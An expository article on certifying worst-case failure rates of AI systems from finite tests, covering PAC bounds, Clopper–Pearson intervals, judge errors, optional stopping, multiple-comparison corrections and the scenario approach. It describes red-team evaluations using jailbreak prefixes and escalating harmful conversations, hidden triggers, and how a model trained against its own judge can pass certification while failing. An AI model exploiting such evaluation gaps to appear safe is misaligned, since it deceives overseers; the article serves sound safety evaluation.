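# Certifying worst-case properties of learned AI systems from finitely many samples

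## What it means to certify a worst case from samples

A learned AI system, such as a language model or an image classifier, gets its behaviour from training on data, not from rules written by a programmer. If the system is large, nobody can read the trained network and confirm that it will never do some forbidden thing. Developers therefore run it on a finite number of test inputs and use the results to decide whether to release it. Users then send it many more inputs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models handle billions a day. Certifying a worst-case property means using the test results to draw a conclusion about the system's worst behaviour on users' inputs, and proving how often that kind of argument goes wrong.

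The difficulty of certifying a worst case from samples predates machine learning. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) described a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2^54 possible pairs of inputs would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform practically none of those multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones it would perform, so its users needed every one to be right. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent, and that the only hope was to reason about the circuit's internal structure. That approach suits a multiplier better than a network with billions of learned weights. Samples can certify only a weaker statement than the absence of bugs, and how much weaker depends on what "worst case" means.

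### One phrase, three targets

Defining a worst case requires a severity score, a number that measures how bad the system's behaviour is on one input, with higher scores being worse. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) lists word blacklists, trained classifiers and human moderators as options. The judge's errors carry over to the certificate. For example, if a classifier overlooks harmful answers in Welsh, the certified failure rate can be low no matter how many harmful answers the system gives in Welsh.

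Even when they have a severity score, people use "worst case" for three different quantities. The true worst case is the highest severity over all allowed inputs, however improbable. A high quantile is a level that severity rarely exceeds; for example, at most one input in a thousand scores above the 99.9% quantile. The failure probability is the chance that a newly drawn input scores at or above a chosen failure threshold.

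Suppose a toy system accepts one million prompts, all equally likely. It answers 999,999 of them harmlessly, with severity 0, and on the remaining one it reveals another user's bank password, with severity 1. Its worst-case severity is 1, its 99.9% quantile is 0, and its failure probability is one in a million, so a developer who cites the quantile and a critic who cites the bad prompt are both right. More than a thousand prompts would have to fail before the quantile changed.

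Whether the average failure rate or the worst case matters more depends on who sends the prompts. If one in a million random queries triggers a failure, a thousand random queries have about a 0.1% chance of triggering it at least once, and a million have about a 63% chance, because 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63. An attacker who already knows a prompt that triggers the failure needs only one query.

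The quantile and the failure probability are closely related. To say that at most a fraction ε of inputs score above some level is to say that the (1 − ε) quantile lies at or below that level. The true worst case stands apart from both, and Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, give the exact relation. They study classifiers under small random changes to the input. Write u(ρ) for the smallest level that severity exceeds with probability at most ρ, and t for the true worst case. Then, for any ρ at least as large as ρ′,

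u(ρ) ≤ u(ρ′) ≤ u(0) ≤ t.

In the toy system, u(ρ) is 0 when ρ is at least one in a million and 1 when ρ is smaller. The quantity u(0), which mathematicians call the essential supremum, can be less than t because it is unaffected by any set of inputs whose total probability is zero. Suppose the bad prompt is allowed but has probability zero under the tester's distribution. Then u(0) is 0 while t is still 1, and the tester could draw prompts forever without discovering the gap.

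### Reading a certificate aloud

All these probabilities are taken over a reference distribution, the distribution from which the tester draws the test inputs. In the toy system, it gives each of the million prompts equal probability.

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 independent prompts from the input distribution and sees no failure. The tester may then certify, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most 0.1%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives this limit as about 3/N after N independent tests without a failure. The 0.1% is ε, the highest probability of failure on the next input that the certificate allows. The 95% is the confidence, 1 − β, which concerns the random draw of the test set. With probability at most β, here 5%, that draw is so unrepresentative that the tester certifies something false.

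Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, speak of "two nested probability layers". In symbols, a certificate has the form

P( P(the next input fails) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − β,

where the inner P runs over the next input and the outer P over all the test sets that the tester might have drawn. Read aloud, slowly, the toy certificate becomes: "I drew my tests by a procedure that leads to a false statement at most one time in twenty. My statement is that a fresh prompt from the same distribution fails at most one time in a thousand." Learning theorists call guarantees of this shape "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Probably" refers to β and "approximately" to ε.

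To illustrate the outer layer, suppose a worse system fails on 1,001 of its million prompts, just over the 0.1% limit. A random draw of 3,000 prompts includes none of those 1,001 about 5% of the time. A tester who gets such a draw issues a false certificate despite making no mistake.

The 95% in the certificate describes the testing procedure, so it does not mean "there is a 95% chance that the system is safe". Once the tester has drawn the prompts, the resulting statement is either true or false. Even a true statement does not establish safety, because a failure probability of 0.1% means a thousand expected failures in a million queries. The certificate for the original toy system is true by a wide margin, but the bad prompt is still there. Samari and colleagues make the same criticism of the inner layer, which cannot exclude rare violations that may be critical.

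A certificate should also name the distribution of inputs it applies to, because its probability has no meaning without one. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying language-model systems, gives the example of certifying that the probability of a safe response is at least 0.99 on a distribution of harm-eliciting prompts.

### Random inputs and random outputs

Language models usually sample their outputs at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal in one run and harmful instructions in another. We have so far ignored this randomness and treated each prompt as either failing or not. Query risk is the probability that a single sampled output for a fixed prompt is a failure. Jones and colleagues call it the elicitation probability, and find that many prompts that seem to produce only refusals have a small but nonzero query risk.

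Two systems can have the same failure probability but very different query risks. Suppose system A is the toy system, with one prompt that always fails, and system B has a query risk of one in a million on every prompt. Both fail with probability one in a million on a random prompt answered once, so a test that takes one answer to each of a set of random prompts cannot tell them apart. But an attacker has to find the bad prompt to make A fail, because repeating an ordinary prompt achieves nothing. To make B fail, the attacker can repeat any prompt, and a million repeats have about a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

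The general rule for n queries with query risks p₁ to pₙ, each answered once, is that at least one failure occurs with probability

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Even when each query has only a small risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of queries. For a thousand independent queries, each with a one-in-a-thousand risk, that chance is about 63%.

Some certificates cover only one of the two sources of chance. Nazeri and colleagues fix the prompt and bound its query risk, so their probability is over the model's outputs alone. The bound does not apply to other prompts, even similar ones. They also remark that a language model's probability of harmful output is rarely exactly zero. The worst output a model could possibly produce is therefore a poor target, since nearly every model could produce something terrible. When outputs are random, the highest query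 risk over all prompts is a more useful target.

### What ties the tests to later use

A sampling guarantee needs some link between the inputs tested and future inputs. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Only a claim about the wider population needs a reference distribution, and a developer who makes any claim about users is making one of this kind, whether or not anyone has written the distribution down.

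The usual link is that the samples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning the tester draws each one separately from the same distribution. A program meets this condition if it uses a fresh random number to pick each test prompt from the same full list. If a tester writes 30 questions and then 100 paraphrases of each, the prompts are not i.i.d. and provide much less evidence than 3,000 separately drawn prompts would.

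Exchangeability is a weaker condition, requiring only that shuffling the order of the data leave their joint distribution unchanged. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives sampling without replacement as a standard case. If the tester draws 3,000 different prompts from the toy system's million, the draws are exchangeable but not independent, because the bad prompt cannot turn up twice. All i.i.d. data are exchangeable, so a theorem that needs only exchangeability applies more widely. Such theorems often guarantee coverage, the probability that a prediction set or threshold contains the new case. For example, if a severity threshold has 90% coverage, the next case stays under it at least nine times in ten.

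Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution tested on and the one met in use. Say somebody posts the toy system's bad prompt on a forum, and it soon makes up 1% of traffic. The system has not changed, but two of the three targets have:

| Target | All prompts equally likely | Bad prompt is 1% of traffic | Nobody sends the bad prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| True worst case | failure | failure | failure |
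| 99.9% quantile | clean | failure | clean |
| Failure probability | one in a million | one in a hundred | zero |

The tester's certified upper bound of 0.1% still holds for the reference distribution, but it is now too low by a factor of ten for the users. An adaptive attacker, who chooses inputs based on the system's earlier responses, is even harder to account for. Someone who rewords a refused request until it works is not drawing from any distribution the tester could have fixed beforehand.

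The tester's access matters as well. With black-box access, a tester sees only inputs and outputs. With white-box access, the tester also sees weights and internal activations, and can trace which neurons respond to a suspicious word. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes a grey zone between the two, where a tester might see the probabilities the model assigns to its words. Those probabilities give the exact chance of any particular answer, which a black-box tester could only estimate by asking repeatedly. Outside evaluators often have only black-box access, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). This is a serious restriction if somebody has planted a hidden trigger, a rare input that sets off bad behaviour.

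### Certificates, estimates and discovered failures

Unlike an estimate, a certificate is a bound with a confidence level proved under stated assumptions. After 3,000 tests of the toy system without a failure, the natural estimate of the failure probability is zero, while the certificate allows up to 0.1%. The estimate happens to be far closer to the true value, but it is too low, and the reader can't tell that from the estimate alone. The certificate is loose but correct. Its proof covers only cases where the assumptions hold, so if the tester's draws were not independent, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to the system.

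One failing prompt proves that the system's true worst case is a failure, if the judge is right. Samples without failures can't prove the opposite unless they cover every input. But finding a failure doesn't show how often the system fails, because a clever searcher might find the same prompt in a system that fails on one input in a million and in one that fails on half of them. A failure is evidence of how common failures are only if it turns up in a random sample of known size.

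The simplest certificates use counts of failures in independent tests to put an upper limit on the failure probability. The scenario approach aims to provide such a limit for a design fitted to the same samples used to certify it. Conformal methods are meant to supply a threshold for the next case while assuming only exchangeability. Impossibility proofs identify what no black-box test can establish, however many queries it uses. When failures are too rare to count, extreme value theory extrapolates beyond the worst scores observed, and rare-event simulation biases the sampling towards failures and then corrects for that bias. Experiments with shifted or adversarial inputs are needed to show how much of a good test result holds outside the reference distribution. Deployment records can show whether the predictions made before release were correct.

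## Bounds from counting failures in independent tests

The certificate for 3,000 clean prompts comes from one line of algebra. Suppose a system fails on a randomly drawn prompt with probability p. One test is clean with probability 1 − p, and N independent tests are all clean with probability (1 − p)^N. This chance shrinks as p grows, and at some failure probability ε it equals β. Solving (1 − ε)^N = β gives

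ε = 1 − β^(1/N).

Any system whose failure probability exceeds ε has less than a β chance of passing every test. So a tester who certifies "the failure probability is at most ε" when the system passes every test, and certifies nothing otherwise, makes a false statement with probability at most β.

For large N the formula is close to ln(1/β)/N. At 95% confidence ln(1/β) is almost exactly 3, so the limit is about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) traces bounds from zero failures to a 1934 paper by Clopper and Pearson and a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

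With N = 3,000 the limit is 0.000998, which still allows about a thousand failures in a million queries. To get the expected number below one, the tester needs an ε below one in a million, which takes about three million tests without a failure. Getting the chance of any failure below 5% takes about 58 million. The tests therefore have to outnumber the queries the guarantee covers, and the same arithmetic applies to the road miles of driverless cars. A developer whose model answers a billion queries a day would need three billion failure-free tests to certify less than one expected failure a day.

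The number of tests required grows more slowly with the confidence level than with a tighter bound ε on the failure rate. Certifying a failure rate of at most 0.1% takes 2,995 tests with no failures at 95% confidence and 6,905 at 99.9%. Lowering ε by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many tests at any fixed confidence level.

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, point out that such bounds depend only on the number of runs and the allowed error rate, not on how the system works, so a complex system needs no more tests than a simple one. They also give a version for severity scores. After 2,995 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that the highest observed score is at least as high as the 99.9% quantile of the score distribution.

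The drawback of this generality is that no formula can give a tighter limit from the same failure-free record. A system whose failure rate equals the limit passes every test with probability β, so a tighter limit would be wrong about that system too often. A tighter bound needs more information than the number of passes and failures.

### When some tests fail

The Clopper–Pearson method extends the argument to any number of failures. If x of N tests fail, the upper limit is the failure probability q at which x or fewer failures would have probability β:

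Σ (from j = 0 to x) C(N, j) q^j (1 − q)^(N − j) = β.

Here C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose which j tests fail. When x = 0, the sum reduces to (1 − q)^N, which gives the zero-failure bound. One failure in 3,000 tests raises the 95% limit from 0.10% to 0.16%. Ten failures raise it to 0.56%, compared with an observed failure rate of 0.33%.

A two-sided interval adds a lower limit and normally allows half of β for each side. The lower limit is the value of q at which the probability of x or more failures is β/2. After N tests with no failures, the upper limit becomes 1 − (β/2)^(1/N), or about 3.7/N at 95% confidence. For the same 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit is therefore 0.12% instead of the one-sided 0.10%.

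The lower limit can certify that a system is dangerous. It is usually zero for models that rarely fail, so Nazeri and colleagues instead compute exact lower bounds from the tree of possible outputs.

Many textbook confidence intervals are approximate and do not guarantee their stated confidence. Vincent and colleagues list several popular ones, including the Wald and Wilson intervals. When no test fails, the Wald interval shrinks to the single point zero, so one passed test would be enough to certify a failure rate of zero.

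### Certified intervals for language models

To use these formulas on a language model, a tester has to define a distribution of prompts, which takes most of the work. Isha Chaudhary and colleagues did this for social bias in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*. They bound the probability of a biased answer because they argue that some prompt will always produce one. Each test uses two prompts that differ only in a detail such as an engineer's gender. Both prompts begin with the same random prefix, assembled from a known jailbreak (a text that gets a model past its refusals) and extra instructions such as "Never include warnings." A classifier then decides whether the two answers treat the two people differently.

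Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, extended the method to whole conversations. They took 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime from a public benchmark, had language models write 100 milder questions around each goal, and linked questions with similar meanings into a graph. A test conversation is a random sequence of these questions and counts as one failure if any answer reveals the harmful information. For each goal, they sampled 50 conversations from each of four distributions. One distribution imitates an attacker who asks questions closer to the goal when the model answers and further from it when the model refuses. This attacker follows a fixed random rule, so the conversations are still independent even though the questions within each one depend on earlier answers.

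OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers of six models from 2024 and 2025. For three of these models, the table gives the median 95% interval for the probability of a harmful answer in a cybercrime conversation.

| Model | Random questions, some with a jailbreak | Random path through the graph | Path ending close to the goal | Attacker who reacts to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0–7.1% |
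| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

The interval of 0–7.1% is the best result any model could have achieved in 50 conversations, since even a perfectly safe model can do no better than zero failures. The method is far better at exposing bad models, as 50 conversations were plenty to show that DeepSeek-R1 usually gave in.

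The choice of distribution had a large effect, which differed between models. Jailbreaks worked best on DeepSeek-R1, while Claude Sonnet 4 mostly resisted them but did much worse when related questions led up to the goal. A developer who tested Claude only with the jailbreak distribution would have got a valid but misleading certificate.

*Lumos* turns specifications like these into short programs. A program samples part of a graph, fills in a prompt template, queries the model and passes the judge's verdicts to a statistical routine. Its developers rewrote the bias and conversation specifications as Lumos programs, using 1,000 samples for the bias test. They also added specifications for models that interpret images. In one, a simulator draws 200 road scenes and the model is asked whether a right turn is possible. The certified interval for Qwen2-VL-7B's probability of answering correctly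 was 78–88% in clear weather and 3–10% in heavy rain.

The correct answer in the rain test was always yes, so the model's mistake was to answer no when the car could have turned. The developers describe this as a critical safety failure, but I would worry more about Llava-1.5-7B, which answered correctly only 19–30% of the time when asked in clear weather whether the car had to stop.

Its errors included advice to keep driving towards a barrier. The certified rate does not separate those errors from needless stops, because a binomial bound counts every failure equally.

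Recording only whether one sampled answer passes or fails also discards information about how likely each prompt is to cause a failure. In a privacy test, *Lumos* used a tool to bound, for each prompt, the probability that the model keeps an email address private. It then averaged these bounds over 50 random prompts using the empirical Bernstein bound, which accepts any value between 0 and 1. For Qwen-3 (4B), the interval averaged 52–76%, whereas Clopper–Pearson on single sampled answers gave 94–99%. According to the paper, the sampled answers reflect only the model's default output settings, while the tool covers everything the model could generate. A certificate should therefore specify the output settings as well as the prompts.

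### Clean records for agents

Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, are expensive to run thousands of times. An evaluator can instead set up several milestones along a dangerous task and test whether the agent gets past each one. In a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each made ten attempts at each of four such milestones and failed every time. The evaluator wants to rule out the agent's success. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would certify, with 97.5% confidence, only that the agent's chance of success on each attempt is at most 8.8%.

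Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues get a much tighter bound from the forty partial attempts by multiplying the success probabilities of the milestones. In the worst case consistent with the record, each milestone has a success probability of 8.8%, so the chance of passing four in a row is about 0.006%. For an agent that keeps trying and returns to the start after every failure, the record is enough to certify at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at single milestones. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same 1% bound holds for only 10 attempts.

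The multiplication relies on the strong assumption that, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of passing a milestone in real use never exceeds its chance from the prepared starting point. Suppose some hidden circumstance lets the agent pass every milestone on 5% of days, and it passes none on other days. Each milestone then has a 5% success rate, but the whole task does too, rather than the lower rate that multiplication gives. The forty attempts do not test the assumption, so the certificate is only as credible as the argument for it.

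### Judges that miss failures

The effect of a judge's mistakes on a certificate is easy to calculate. Suppose the judge misses a share m of real failures. A system with failure probability p then appears to fail with probability (1 − m)p, and the tests bound only that apparent rate. From (1 − m)p ≤ ε it follows that

p ≤ ε / (1 − m).

If the judge misses half of all failures, 3,000 tests with no recorded failures certify a failure rate of at most 0.2% instead of 0.1%. If it misses nine in ten, the bound rises to 1%. False alarms leave an upper bound valid, since they only add to the count, but they can make a lower bound too high. The high lower bounds for DeepSeek-R1 therefore depend on GPT-4o not having mistaken harmless answers for harmful ones.

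Testers usually correct for this by measuring m, the fraction of failures the judge misses, on failures that people have confirmed. Suppose the judge catches 90 out of 100. The correction uses two bounds that must both hold, so the tester gives each of them half of the 5% error allowance. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound on m is then 17.6%, and the upper bound on the apparent failure rate from the 3,000 clean tests is 0.123%. Dividing 0.123% by 1 − 0.176 gives a corrected limit of 0.15%.

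This works only if the 100 confirmed failures resemble the ones the system would produce. If the system has no recorded failures, the tester must collect them from other models or from deliberate attacks, and the judge may be better at catching those. People could instead review a random sample of the system's outputs, but certifying a failure rate below 0.1% that way takes about 3,000 reviews with no failures found, which would make the judge unnecessary.

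*Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* also warns that learned evaluators can introduce dependencies that violate a certificate's assumptions, so that a system looks certified while breaking its safety constraints. For example, a developer might train a model against the same judge that later certifies it. Training then favours failures the judge misses, so a miss rate measured before training is too low.

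### Stopping when the results look good

The formulas also assume that the tester chose N in advance. Suppose a tester plans 3,000 tests and sees one failure. One failure in 4,750 tests would also certify 0.1%, so the tester runs another 1,750, sees no more failures and issues the certificate. Either plan alone has an error rate of at most 5%. But a tester who switches plans this way will certify a system with a failure rate just over 0.1% about 7.6% of the time, because the system gets a second chance to pass.

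Extending the test more times makes this worse. In Nazeri and colleagues' plots, the interval jumps whenever a harmful output turns up. Between failures its upper bound drifts down, so a tester who can stop at any time can wait for a low point. If the number of tests is unlimited, a system whose failure rate is barely above the allowed maximum is almost certain to pass eventually. Giving up at the first failure is harmless because the tester then issues no certificate.

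The simplest repair is to set both N and the permitted number of failures before testing. A tester who wants to check results along the way can divide β among the checks. In an open-ended series, the first check might get an error allowance of 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on, halving each time so that the total never exceeds 5%. If no test has failed by the tenth check, the limit is about 9.9/N instead of 3/N. Anytime-valid methods are designed for repeated checking, and their guarantee holds whenever the tester stops.

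### Certifying the best of several candidates

Vincent and colleagues illustrate the problem of selection with 100 identical robot controllers. A developer tests each one separately, computes a 95% bound for each and picks the controller with the lowest bound. Since they all perform equally well, the choice doesn't matter, but the lowest bound comes from the luckiest set of tests. It is correct only if all 100 bounds are correct, and the chance of that can be as low as 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

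The Bonferroni correction fixes this by dividing β by the number of candidates, c. If a candidate passes all N tests, its limit becomes about ln(c/β)/N, which is 7.6/N for 100 candidates at 95% confidence. Comparing 100 candidates therefore takes about two and a half times as many tests per candidate as certifying one. The correction works even if all the candidates face the same test cases. The slightly less strict Šidák correction, 1 − (1 − β)^(1/c), requires separate tests for each candidate. Alternatively, the developer can pick a winner on one set of tests and certify it on a fresh set without any correction. When a developer fits a design to the samples instead of choosing from a short list, the scenario theorem applies.

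Readers of published intervals can make the same mistake by quoting only the most striking ones. Wang and colleagues have 1,632 intervals, one for each combination of 68 goals, four distributions and six models. Each is valid on its own, but up to about 80 could be expected to miss the true value, and the most striking intervals are more likely to be among them.

In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) apply these corrections to guardrails, which are filters that block malicious inputs or unsafe outputs. Their guardrail is an ordinary language model with a written instruction to answer BLOCK or ALLOW. They look for an instruction that lets through as many harmless cases as possible, subject to a certified limit on the share of attacks it misses. Their first method generates 20 instructions from training data and tests them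 all on separate data. It divides a total error allowance of 10% equally among the instructions, so each gets 0.5%.

One dataset has 149 attacks for certification. With the correction, an instruction can miss at most 5 of them and still be certified to have a miss rate of at most 10%. A single candidate tested with the full 10% allowance for false certification could miss 9. None of the 20 instructions qualified with either of the two language models tested.

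Their second method rewrites instructions in response to earlier certification results. Because the data then help determine which candidates exist, an ordinary Bonferroni correction over a fixed list does not cover this method. It instead uses a reusable holdout, which gives the search only restricted, sometimes rounded answers about the certification data and limits the total error across those answers. The method found a certifiable instruction in all 12 prompt-injection settings, compared with 8 for the first method, and every certified instruction stayed within its limit on separate test data.

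Jawad and colleagues also repeated the second method on 50 random splits of one dataset, with a permitted miss rate of 20%. It certified an instruction in 49 of them, and all 49 met the limit on test data, with an average miss rate of 9%. The guarantee covers only one attempt per attack and does not cover an attacker who adapts.

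## The scenario approach: how many samples a worst-case design needs

A Bonferroni correction divides β by the number of candidates, which is impossible when a developer adjusts a continuous setting, because there are infinitely many candidates. Suppose a model's severity scores tend to rise with prompt length. Its developer wants a severity limit of the form a + b × length that no prompt's score exceeds and that is as low as possible at a typical length of 200 words. Every prompt a user could send constrains a and b, because the limit must be at least as high as that prompt's score, and there are far too many possible prompts to list.

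The scenario approach keeps only the constraints from N randomly drawn inputs, or scenarios. The developer scores 3,000 random prompts, and a computer finds the lowest line that lies on or above all 3,000 scores. No sampled score lies above the line, but only because the developer fitted the line to those scores. The zero-failure bound doesn't apply, since it needs a limit that the developer fixed before testing. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, asked how often such a fitted design fails on inputs that weren't used to fit it.

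In this setting, a design x consists of d numbers, and each input δ imposes a condition f(x, δ) ≤ 0. The designer minimises some cost subject to the sampled conditions. In the example, x is the pair (a, b), so d = 2, and f is the prompt's score minus the limit. The conditions must be convex in x, meaning that if two designs satisfy an input's condition, every weighted average of them does too. The design's failure probability, V(x), is the probability of drawing an input whose condition x violates.

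### Support constraints

Fitting the line is like lowering a ruler onto a row of nails of different heights. The ruler comes to rest on two nails, one on either side of the 200-word mark, and removing any other nail doesn't move it. The two prompts these nails represent are support constraints, which are sampled conditions whose removal changes the solution. A convex problem with d variables has at most d support constraints, however large the sample.

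This fact leads quickly to a bound on the average failure probability. Draw N + 1 prompts and fit the line to the first N. The last prompt breaks the limit only if adding it to the fit would move the line, which would make it a support constraint of the full set. At most d of the N + 1 prompts are support constraints, and each prompt is equally likely to come last. Averaged over all draws, therefore,

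average of V ≤ d / (N + 1).

For d = 1 this is 1/(N + 1), a figure that conformal methods reach by another route.

Calafiore and Campi used Markov's inequality to turn the average into a certificate. By this inequality, a nonnegative quantity with average m exceeds ε with probability at most m/ε. This gives the condition N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10^-6, even a design with one variable needs about a billion samples.

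### The exact count

Three years later, Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, replaced the average with a bound on the whole distribution of V. For every convex problem with d variables,

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ (from i = 0 to d − 1) C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N − i).

The right-hand side is the sum from the Clopper–Pearson limit, so fitting d variables gives the same limit as observing d − 1 failures in the same number of samples. The 95% limit for the developer's two-variable line is therefore 0.16%, as it was for one failure in 3,000 tests. With eleven variables the limit is 0.56%, the same as for ten failures.

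The proof starts with problems that have exactly d support constraints in practically every draw. Let α be the failure probability of a design fitted to only d samples. The other N − d samples all satisfy that design with probability (1 − α)^(N − d), and when they do, the first d samples are the support constraints of the whole set. There are C(N, d) ways to choose which samples support the design. All are equally likely and exactly one of them occurs, so their probabilities add up to one. If F is the distribution of α, then

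C(N, d) ∫ (1 − α)^(N − d) dF(α) = 1 for every N ≥ d.

Only F(α) = α^d satisfies all of these equations. The probability that the final design has V above ε is the part of the integral from ε to 1, which equals the binomial sum.

In other problems, some draws have fewer than d support constraints. The smallest circle around a set of points has three variables, two for its centre and one for its radius, but two points far apart can be enough to determine it. Campi and Garatti prove that such cases can only improve the guarantee. They also show that no smaller bound holds for all convex problems, because problems with d support constraints meet this bound exactly.

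Solving the sum for N takes a computer. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a simpler condition that is always sufficient:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

For ε = 0.001 and β = 10^-6, the three conditions require these sample sizes:

| Variables d | Markov's inequality | Binomial sum | Simple condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 13,809 | about 29,600 |
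| 10 | 10 billion | about 32,700 | about 47,600 |
| 100 | 100 billion | about 155,000 | about 227,600 |

The simple condition requires about twice as many samples as necessary at d = 1 and about one and a half times as many at d = 10. Going from one variable to ten multiplies the exact count by only 2.4, because most of the samples for a single variable are needed to reach the very high confidence.

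The case d = 1 covers the most obvious worst-case estimate, the highest severity observed. Suppose the developer replaces the sloping line with a single flat limit h. The lowest h that no sampled score exceeds is the sampled maximum, and the binomial sum reduces to (1 − ε)^N, so the theorem gives the same bound as Vincent and colleagues do for the highest observed score. This bound does not limit how far above the sampled maximum a new input might score.

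Adding h as a variable turns any search for the best worst case into a scenario problem. Campi and colleagues design a noise-cancelling controller with two adjustable gains for a system whose parameters are uncertain. The two gains and h, the upper limit on the variance of the output, give d = 3. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10^-10, they draw 5,206 sets of parameters and find gains that keep the variance at or below 1.16 for all of them. The certificate extends this bound to all but at most 1% of the possible systems.

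None of these counts depends on the distribution of the inputs or on how complicated the inputs are. Garatti and Campi's *Risk and Complexity in Scenario Optimization* stresses that the inputs can form any set, even one with no notion of distance, so the guarantee can't come from samples covering the set. The theorem therefore works for prompts as well as for numbers. The required number of samples does grow with the number of parameters being chosen. At ε = 0.001, the simple condition would require about two trillion samples for a network with a billion weights, and the theorem would not apply anyway, because training such a network is not a convex problem. In practice, developers can use the theorem to fit a few parameters on top of a trained network.

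### Judging a design by its observed complexity

The theorem's bound counts all d variables even when fewer than d samples determine the design. A designer can instead count the support constraints after solving the problem, by removing samples one at a time and checking whether the solution changes. Garatti and Campi call this count the complexity of the solution and use it to derive upper and lower limits on V. Their later paper, *On the consistency of the risk evaluation in the scenario approach* (2021), shows that the resulting intervals are centred on the complexity divided by N.

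Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, restate the upper limit in its most general form. For an observed complexity k below N, the certified level is ε(k) = 1 − t, where t is the solution between 0 and 1 of

(β/N) Σ (from m = k to N − 1) C(m, k) t^(m − k) = C(N, k) t^(N − k).

For a design with ten variables fitted to 32,700 samples, with β = 10^-6, the original theorem certifies a violation probability of at most 0.1%, whatever the samples look like. If only two samples turn out to support the design, the new rule lowers that bound to 0.07%. If ten do, the bound is 0.12%, slightly worse than the original, because the designer gives up some tightness in exchange for setting the bound after seeing the complexity.

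Designers can also discard samples. A few extreme prompts might force the severity limit so high that it becomes useless, so the developer may prefer to let those prompts exceed it. With a flat limit, discarding the ten highest of 3,000 scores gives a 95% bound of 0.56%, the same as for a fixed limit that failed ten times. With more variables the bound is higher, since the designer also chooses which samples to drop. The complexity rule can handle this by counting every sample that the final design violates. Two support constraints and eight violated samples make a complexity of ten, so the ten-variable design would again get 0.12%. *Scen-Opt* (2026), a software toolbox, computes certificates in this way.

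### Designs without convexity

Without convexity, the number of variables no longer limits the number of support constraints. Suppose someone wants the earliest free hour in a day that starts with eight back-to-back meetings. The only variable is the hour, but all eight meetings are support constraints, because cancelling any of them would free an earlier hour. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) gives a formal counterexample in which the number of support constraints has no upper limit, so the standard theorem cannot give a sample size.

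Complexity offers a way round this. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extended the theory to non-convex problems and to decisions that involve no optimisation. In the version that Carè and colleagues use, the design rule must give the same design whatever the order of the samples, keep that design if new samples all satisfy it, and change it if any new sample violates it.

Ordinary neural-network training violates the first two requirements. The order of the training data affects the final weights, and training on more examples usually changes them even when the network already handles those examples correctly. A developer would have to use a special training procedure or apply the theorem only to a later step, such as setting a threshold.

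According to *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026), finding the smallest set of samples that reproduces a non-convex solution can be a very hard combinatorial problem. In a convex problem, the designer can usually consider only the samples that touch the solution, but in a non-convex one, other samples may matter too. Overestimating the complexity is safe because it only loosens the bound. But the designer can't fix a sufficient N in advance, because the complexity is known only after the solution is found.

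### Properties checked after the design is fixed

A developer often wants to know whether a finished design has a property that the fitting procedure did not account for. Carè and colleagues show how to certify such a property with the samples already used for the design. Their bound is still ε(k), but k now counts the support constraints plus any other samples on which the finished design lacks the property.

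Suppose the developer fits the sloping severity limit to 32,700 prompts and two of them support it. Eight other sampled prompts exceed a stricter line, set 0.1 below the fitted one. Adding the two supporting prompts gives a count of ten, so with β = 10^-6 at most 0.12% of new prompts exceed the stricter line. Ten failures in a fresh set of 32,700 tests would give a bound of 0.11%, so the developer gets nearly the same bound without a separate test set.

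Carè and colleagues suggest that when the real goal is too hard to optimise, a designer can optimise an easier substitute and then certify how often the result meets the real goal. This is close to how developers build learned systems. But the theorem applies to a fixed property, so a developer who tries a hundred properties and reports the one with the best bound needs the same correction as one who picks the best of a hundred controllers. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026) addresses the related case of a design that must satisfy several criteria at once.

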